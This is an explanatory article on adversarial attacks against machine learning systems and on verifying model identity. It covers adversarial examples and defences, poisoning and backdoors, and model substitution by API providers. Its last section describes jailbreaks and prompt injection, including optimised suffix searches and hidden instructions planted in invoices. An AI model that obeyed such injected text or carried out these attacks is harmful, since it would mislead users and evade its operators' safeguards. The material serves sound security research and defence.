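# Adversarial attacks on machine learning systems and the security of model identity

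## What an attacker can change, and what a model's identity consists of

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn statistically from data. An attacker might alter a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, plant bad examples in a model's training data (known as poisoning), or copy a model by sending it enough questions. The field is older than the current generation of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to work on computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

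Model identity is the set of facts that specify which model someone means: its origin, exact weights, running configuration and operator. A person who uses a model over the internet typically sees a name and some answers, and has to take the rest on trust. Model identity overlaps with the subject of adversarial attacks because many attacks involve passing one model off as another. Breaking into a developer's servers and copying the weights is ordinary computer intrusion, which NIST leaves to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

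### From training data to an agent

A trained model is a mathematical function. Write it f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for the weights, a long list of numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that settle what the function does. Training needs a loss, L, which measures how far an output is from the right answer y. It starts from more or less random weights and looks for weights that make the average loss over n training examples small:

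minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Training uses the gradient, a list of slopes that shows, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and the right answer is the token that does come next.

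An attacker can run the same calculation on the input x, holding the weights fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows which small changes to each pixel push the model fastest towards a mistake. This works very well on images. Text is harder because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Computing the gradient also requires the weights. An attacker without them has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

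Several stages, and often several organisations, lie between the data and the person who uses the model. A developer gathers data, much of it from the web, and pre-trains the model on it. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, better dataset. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. The result is a file of weights. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep it and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive answers. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the user's, and filters on inputs and outputs. The model may also be part of an agent, a program that repeatedly prompts the model, carries out the actions it selects, such as sending an email or making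 a payment, and feeds the results back to it.

### Stating a threat model

Suppose a company pays for API access to a named language model and uses it to read invoices. Its software sends in each document, and the model returns the supplier, the amount due and the bank account to pay. No one can say whether this arrangement is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a security claim without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also determines what counts as breaking the defence. If the inventors of a defence claim that it withstands changes to an image up to a certain size, on a certain measure of size, then a critic who gets past it with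 another kind of change has learned something useful but has not broken the defence.

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. Three of the goals are long established in computer security. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as the wrong bank account. An availability attack stops other people from using the system. A privacy compromise exposes information that was supposed to stay hidden, which for NIST includes a model's weights and architecture. Generative models add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants to get round the restrictions the system's owner has put on its output. The report's index of attacks also has a branch for supply-chain attacks, which fits a little awkwardly because it describes how an attack arrives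 (through a bought-in dataset or a downloaded model, for example), and such an attack still has one of the other goals.

As of mid-November 2026, NIST had not replaced this edition, which dates from March 2025. Its page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues listed only a corrected file from April 2025 and a June 2025 note about an error on one page of the index. The previous edition, from January 2024, called the misuse class "abuse". Vassilev explained in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that NIST changed the name to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards.

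An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the weights and can compute gradients, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, for instance when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further by whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind each output or just the final text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. The invoice company has black-box access, and its provider decides how many of the probabilities it sees.

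### The invoice reader under attack

What an attacker can change depends mostly on what he has access to. A supplier controls the invoices. A dishonest supplier could alter a scan in ways that a clerk would not notice and get the model to misread the amount. The altered scan would then be an adversarial example. He could also hide a line of text in the document that instructs the model to report a different bank account. This is prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads through the same channel. The hidden line could also set the model a long and useless task, or get it to leak other documents it has read, so prompt injection can serve integrity, availability and privacy goals.

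Other attackers only need to send queries. An employee could use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the developer fine-tuned the model on other firms' invoices, a patient user might recover parts of them, or at least find out whether a particular invoice was in the training set. A rival of the developer could try to use the model's answers to copy its weights or behaviour, which is called model extraction. Training a new model on those answers is called distillation, which developers also do legitimately with their own models.

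Other attackers never access the company's system. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to poison a model by buying one of the listed domains and putting new content there. If the planted examples teach the model to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase, the attacker has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the chosen trigger is in the input. If the company runs an open-weight model itself, it might download a doctored copy that somebody has uploaded under a familiar name.

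NIST's index has no entry for model substitution, in which an API provider quietly serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It also has no entry for false claims of authority, which start to matter once the company replaces its invoice reader with an agent that pays the invoices. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, guidance that NIST and two other US agencies issued on 16 October 2026 separates these cases from attacks. The agencies treat whatever an agent does because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, and they reserve the term "control incident" for significant departures that neither the operator nor an adversary asked for.

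### Four questions about identity

A model's name does not reliably identify its weights, because the same name can later point to different ones. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) therefore lists two identifiers for each of the five models it tested: the tag, which is the name used to request the model from the software, and a digest that identifies the weights. The researchers took the digests for four models a day after collecting their data. They ran the fifth, Gemma 4 E4B, in April but took its digest at the end of July, and they concede that this digest does not establish which weights they used. An API customer is much less able to identify a model's weights than these researchers, who ran the models on their own hardware and kept records.

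It helps to divide identity into four questions, since they call for different kinds of evidence.

A start-up might sell the invoice company a model "trained from scratch" that is really a fine-tuned version of somebody else's. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so comparing the two models' files will show only that they differ, not whether one was derived from the other. Evidence of derivation has to be statistical. It comes from a provenance fingerprint, a natural or planted feature that remains in the derived model and that an unrelated model would be unlikely to have.

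It is easier to determine whether a file is the one its publisher released, because this only requires checking that every bit matches. But a match doesn't establish the model's quality. If the publisher's own training data contained a backdoor, the genuine file contains it too.

The third question, whether the named model produced a given answer, matters to API customers, who never see the file. The question is ambiguous because people use "the model" to mean either the weights or the whole service. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) distinguishes the weights and the decoding procedure, which picks tokens from the model's probabilities, from the proprietary system around them, whose other features also affect what a user sees. *Forty Questions* (2026), a study that identifies language models from one-word answers, reports four API endpoints whose answers did not match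 the advertised model. It attributes the mismatch at an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 to a likely difference in configuration, while the one sold as Llama 4 Maverick looked like another lab's model. Of these two, only the second would be a substitution in the ordinary sense.

The final question is on whose authority the agent acts. Its weights can't settle this, because two agents may run identical weights, one on behalf of the invoice company and one on behalf of a fraudster. The bank needs evidence of delegation, meaning that the company granted this agent a limited and checkable right to act for it. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed stronger governance of agents' accounts, credentials and permissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

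### Why test results depend on identity

A safety test result or benchmark score applies only to the model the testers evaluated. If the invoice company chose its model based on a published safety report, it needs reason to think the API still serves that model. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends treating certification as perishable, since a validation "describes one model endpoint on one date".

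*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models, looking for a chain that links the identifier returned by the API, the snapshot evaluated in the company's safety report, and the content policy governing that snapshot. It found no complete chain at any of them. Anthropic provided part of the chain by naming the exact snapshot it had evaluated, but outsiders could not verify the link between that snapshot and the API.

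Testers can be unsure whether they tested a model or the system around it. When outside researchers sent unsafe prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini before its release, the API rejected many of them as policy violations, apparently before the model received them. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) therefore presents its findings as an assessment of the whole API rather than the model alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for model evaluations, tries to prevent this confusion by asking developers to specify which tested versions, if any, were identical to the deployed one, and which had all safeguards switched on.

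Even compressing a model can invalidate earlier test results. Operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can exploit common quantisation methods to make a model that appears benign at full precision but is harmful once quantised.

### Hashes, signatures and error rates

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits in one common version. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash, and if the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. So a publisher can post the hash of a model file, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website can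 probably also replace the hash posted next to it.

To create a public-key signature, the publisher uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to sign the file's hash, and makes the matching public key known. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the private key. Users still need to know that the public key belongs to the publisher and that nobody has stolen the private key.

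Tests of whether one model was derived from another, or of which model wrote an answer, usually give a statistical result, so their error rates matter. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. If an auditor checks 1,000 API endpoints, five of them run by dishonest providers, a test that catches all five and has a false-positive rate of 1% will also flag about ten endpoints run by honest providers. About two thirds of the auditor's accusations will then be false.

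A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as the evidence in hand if the suspect model is not a copy. Suppose a developer has trained its model to give arbitrary answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and an unrelated model would match each answer half the time by chance. The probability that such a model matches 18 or more is 211 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0002. The probability that the suspect is not a copy is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely copying was to begin with. If unrelated models tend to agree with one another, as models with similar training data well might, then the assumed match rate of one half is wrong and the true p-value is larger.

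### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Ordinary testing measures how a system behaves on average, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly, so defences must be tested against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows the defence and is restricted only by the threat model.

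In cryptography, the assumption that the attacker knows the design is called Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work published in 1883. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. An adaptive attacker does not need white-box access. A supplier who knows how the invoice company's filter works can design a document to get past it without seeing any weights.

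Defences have a poor record under such attacks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Athalye and his co-authors found that seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Those seven made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the underlying mistakes in place. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks on them.

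The same pattern has appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources, so the result shows that the defences can fail, but not what resources a real attacker would need to defeat them.

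A defence that seems to work in a naive test can do much worse in an adaptive one. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attacks that infer whether particular data was in a model's training set, and scores them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One defence reduced a naive attack's AUC to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the defence reached 0.694 by switching to a different statistic.

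Tests of identity have to meet the same standard, because the party being tested may be the adversary. A provider that can recognise an auditor's questions could answer them with the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one.

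## Small input changes that cause wrong predictions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it label them "ostrich". In one sample, the average change was under 1% of the brightness range, and the altered photographs looked the same as the originals. Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar attacks that year against simpler classifiers, including a detector of malicious PDF files.

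Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that an image very close to a correctly classified one would get the same label.

### Computing the change

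An attacker usually keeps the change to each input value within a limit, ε. An image file typically stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common limit ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels. Some researchers limit the ℓ2 distance instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that needs only one gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

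x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x; w), y ) )

The attacker raises each pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive, and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative.

Small changes can matter because their effects add up across a model's inputs, and images have a great many inputs. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each input by 0.1, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. Choosing the directions at random would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes would cancel. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε and the average weight size is m, the score rises by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input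 moves further.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small input changes to cause wrong predictions, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their one-step attack changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.25) and made a digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

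A single step relies on the slope at the starting point, and the slope changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xᵗ; w), y ) ) )

The attacker starts from a random point within the limit. After each step, the projection, Proj, moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. A typical setting is ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so without the projection a pixel value could move by 20/255. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

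Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from 2017, looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

Here g is positive until the chosen wrong label outscores all the others, and the attacker tries different values of c to balance keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses PGD when the limit applies to each pixel and this attack when it applies to ℓ2 distance, but notes that the choice of optimiser matters far less than running it for many steps. Attackers can also use gradients to help choose a text suffix that makes a language model comply with a harmful request.

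### Attacking without the weights

Adversarial examples that an attacker builds on his own model sometimes also fool the target model. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one small digit network caused an error rate of 20.3% on a second network with different layer sizes, while stronger random noise caused no errors on the second network. Examples made for the second network caused an error rate of only 6.6% on the first. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tested a harder task, getting a second network to give the same chosen wrong label. Examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded 52.1% of the time when the two networks shared a design and differed only in their training runs.

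The attacker can also query the target. If the API returns probabilities, the attacker can raise and then lower one pixel value and use the change in probabilities to estimate one entry of the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full gradient would take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks therefore estimate the gradient from random directions, or skip it and keep any random change that lowers the probability of the right label. An attacker who sees only the final label can start from an image that already gets a wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, checking at every step that the label stays wrong.

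### Road signs and eyeglass frames

Unlike a supplier who emails a scan, someone standing in front of a camera doesn't control every pixel, so their alteration has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. Attackers therefore optimise the alteration for its average result over many random transformations of the image, rather than for one exact view.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They changed only the pixels that the frames would cover and optimised the pattern over several photographs of the wearer. They also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. Depending on the pattern, the system either failed to recognise the wearer or identified them as a specific other person. The researchers had white-box access and tested the frames indoors.

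In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves, and it only had to label pictures of signs, so the result doesn't establish that a commercial car would fail to stop.

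The frames and stickers were plainly visible. They changed the pixels they covered by far more than 8/255, and the attackers relied on people not finding them suspicious.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account explains how a small change can have a large effect, but it does less to explain why two separately trained networks should make the same mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the mistakes come from real patterns in the data. For a task with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call any number computed from the input, h(x), a useful feature if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·h(x) is positive. The feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each input, within the allowed limit, to make y·h(x) as small as possible. A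 non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, so a network learns both kinds.

They supported this with two experiments. Starting with a network trained to resist attack, they altered an unrelated image for every training image until the network's internal representations of the two matched. This kept the features that the robust network used and made the others useless. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

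In the other experiment, researchers altered each training image so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labeled the image with that wrong class. For example, a picture of a dog, changed imperceptibly, was labeled a cat. Every label in the training set looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on that set classified unaltered test images well. Only the adversarial changes connected the pictures to their labels, so the changes that made dogs register as cats must have contained something also found in pictures of real cats.

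Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples contain no features that help classify real images. He attacked one network while penalising any change that affected ten others. The attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the target, but only 0.8% transferred to a new network. A new network trained on these examples, with the attack's target classes as labels, classified 2.5% of real images correctly, against 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples. He also built a task of telling black images from white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves the task and withstands changes of 0.9, but a network trained until it fitted the wrong labels changed its answer after a change of 0.01.

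In a reply published with the objection, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist. They said they had claimed only that useful non-robust features partly cause adversarial examples, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. That seems right, and Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between features and transfer. Their further claim, that networks trained on the mislabelled images learn the hidden features better than the visible ones, holds in his replication with an ℓ2 limit (33.2% against 27.3%) but not with a per-pixel limit (23.7% against 40.4%). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two causes and describes adversarial bugs as blind spots of one set of weights.

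*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people can see, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that at least one cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, so an attacker can change one by slightly altering many others. The paper says that no explanation is widely accepted.

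Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed a more recent, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until the network classified it as, say, a cat. For an ordinary classifier of small images with 3,072 values each, the set had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set with that many dimensions fills most of the space, so almost any image lies close to it. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from very low to the maximum.

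Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. Starting the search from noise probably inflates the measured dimension somewhat, although the search would have to remove most of the noise if a network recognised only realistic cats. It is also unclear from the correlation whether high dimension causes the fragility or only accompanies it.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues turned this idea into a min-max problem:

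minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; w), y ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the training program solves approximately with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, which reduced its error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

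Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel gains only modest robustness to changes measured in other ways.

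Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, and papers on them seldom report this loss against a proper baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with conventionally trained ones. Where a score existed for a conventional model with exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the test. The features account predicts a loss like this, because a network that can't use non-robust features has less information.

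### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training held up best when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested defences in 2018. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a related version kept 15%. The attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partially broke the other.

Some of these defences cleaned up the image with a step that had no usable slope, which stops a gradient calculation. Athalye and his co-authors ran the step normally but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which worked because the cleaned image was close to the original. Other defences transformed the image at random, which made each gradient misleading, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random transformations. Defences that passed the image through a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode.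 The attackers avoided this problem by rewriting the calculation in terms of a different variable, so that they didn't need to differentiate through the chain.

The study changed how researchers check a defence by giving them signs that the attack used to test it is flawed. A white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box attack isn't working properly. The same is true if a single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, or if random guessing finds mistakes that the gradient search missed. An attacker who may change the image without limit should succeed every time, since they can replace it with a picture of something else. A lower success rate means the evaluators need a better attack.

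Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated part of this work with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning and includes one that doesn't use gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they retested more than 50 defended models and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The leaderboard excludes models with random steps, optimisation loops or mostly zero gradients, the features that concealed gradients in 2018. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, also invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence. An early version of the leaderboard listed one published defence with 91.03% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under attack.

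### Robust accuracy and scale

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Most researchers measure it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as horse and truck. With a limit of 8/255, Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and by November 2020 the best model had reached 65.87%. Bunzel's July 2026 survey lists the current leaders. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

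| Test | Limit on each value | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best conventional model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three leading models come from MeanSparse, a 2024 method, and Bunzel found no newer entries on the leaderboard. Someone may have done better without submitting a model, but there is no public record of improvement in about two years. Image classifiers still misclassify a quarter of the images under attack in one of the field's easiest tests.

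Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more data and computing would solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images and measured how robustness grew. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, three percentage points above the previous record. The fitted curves flatten out near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, while their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. This estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude for one family of methods, and a better training method could change it.

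People shown the attacked images also scored about 90%. On roughly a tenth of the images, the permitted change had altered what the picture seemed to show, so the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that the 75.28% should be compared with about 90% rather than 100%.

Later work gives little reason to think existing methods have solved the problem. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust of their 18 networks confidently assigned vast numbers of images to classes that no person would choose. The images began to make sense to people only in the few classes where the set of images the network confidently assigned to the class had shrunk to nearly the dimension of real photographs.

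### Guarantees from random noise

A score under AutoAttack is an upper bound, because somebody may invent a stronger attack. Certified defences provide a lower bound, in the form of a proof that no change within some distance can alter the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with any classifier. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then the answer stays the same for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

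R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof finds the worst case. When an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by d. In the original cloud, a share p of the copies gets the winning label. That share falls fastest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement, separates those copies from the rest. It then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. The label keeps its majority until the share reaches one half, at d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

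A radius of 0.64 is not directly comparable to 8/255, because the radius limits the ℓ2 distance across the whole image and 8/255 limits the change to each value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, an ℓ2 distance of 0.64 allows about 3/255 per value. For an image with 150,528 values, it allows about 0.4/255, a tenth of the leaderboard's ImageNet limit.

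The operator has to estimate p from the noisy copies. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 copies per image to get guarantees that hold with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 got the same label, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify. Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee is only that the label won't change within the radius, so a wrong label can have a large certified radius.

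### Vision-language models

Many current systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, and the invoice reader may well be one of them. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of visual tokens, which a language model then processes alongside the user's question. Some of these encoders come from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Salvatore and colleagues found that this broad training had not removed the weakness. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, and so did the set for a caption of random letters.

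In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. They adjusted the pixels of one picture until each of its visual tokens resembled the token at the same position in another picture. They counted a success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there, and denied that the original was. Earlier attacks of this type had usually needed limits of 8/255 or more on the change to each pixel value, which made the models seem robust to smaller changes. On Qwen3-VL, the new attack succeeded on 8.7% of image pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. Video was more vulnerable, with a success rate of 35.9% at 1/255, where each value changes by at most one level.

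In many other cases the model reported both objects, or blended the two pictures into one plausible scene. In one successful attack, which made the model mistake a dog for a cat, it described a cat lying on the sunlit steps from the dog's picture. Someone who read only the description would have had no reason to doubt it.

These figures apply when the attacker has white-box access and the image reaches the model without compression or rescaling. Zhang and colleagues chose these conditions to measure the smallest change that works, rather than how difficult an attack would be in practice. A dishonest supplier would have white-box access if the company used an open-weight model, but his altered scan would also have to work after any resizing by the company's software. An attacker without the weights can compute the change using a public encoder similar to the target's, usually with a limit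 of 8/255 to 16/255.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reduces the computation needed for white-box attacks by taking gradients through the image encoder alone, rather than also through the much larger language model. Adversarial training works as a defence for these models too, but *T-VSS* (2026) notes that it typically requires labelled data, a continual supply of new adversarial examples, and costly retraining of a large model.

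## Jailbreaks and prompt injection against language models

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use text to get a language model to do something it shouldn't. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help making a chemical weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who writes an email, web page or invoice that the model later reads, and the victim is usually the user.

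*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also describes direct prompt injection, where users type instructions that override those of the company running the application. For example, a customer might get a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1. The user is again the attacker, and the company is the victim. A jailbreak, by contrast, might not contradict any instruction in the prompt, because it targets the behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

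### Why both attacks are possible

A chat program joins the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins and whether it came from the developer, the user or an outside source. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Training makes the model more likely to follow instructions marked as the user's than instructions marked as part of a document, but the calculation does not enforce this priority.

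In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the database may execute part of that text as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never interpret it as an instruction. He argues that language models have no such separation because they only predict the next token.

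Developers train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes refusal the most probable response to similar requests. An unfamiliar phrasing, or a conversation in which the harmful answer looks like the natural continuation, can lower that probability until the model complies. Operators who want a check outside the model usually add a classifier, which is also a learned model that an attacker can try to fool.

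### Families of jailbreak

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known optimised suffix attack in 2023. The attacker appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with a statement of agreement. After such an opening, the most probable continuation is often the requested content. The search uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. This is slow. Nasr and colleagues put the number at 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) for a suffix of only 20 tokens.

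Automated rewriting produces ordinary sentences and doesn't require access to the target model's weights. A language model proposes prompts, the attacker's program tries them on the target and scores the responses, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. Nasr and colleagues used two versions. One trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The other was a genetic algorithm that kept the most successful prompts and had a language model vary them.

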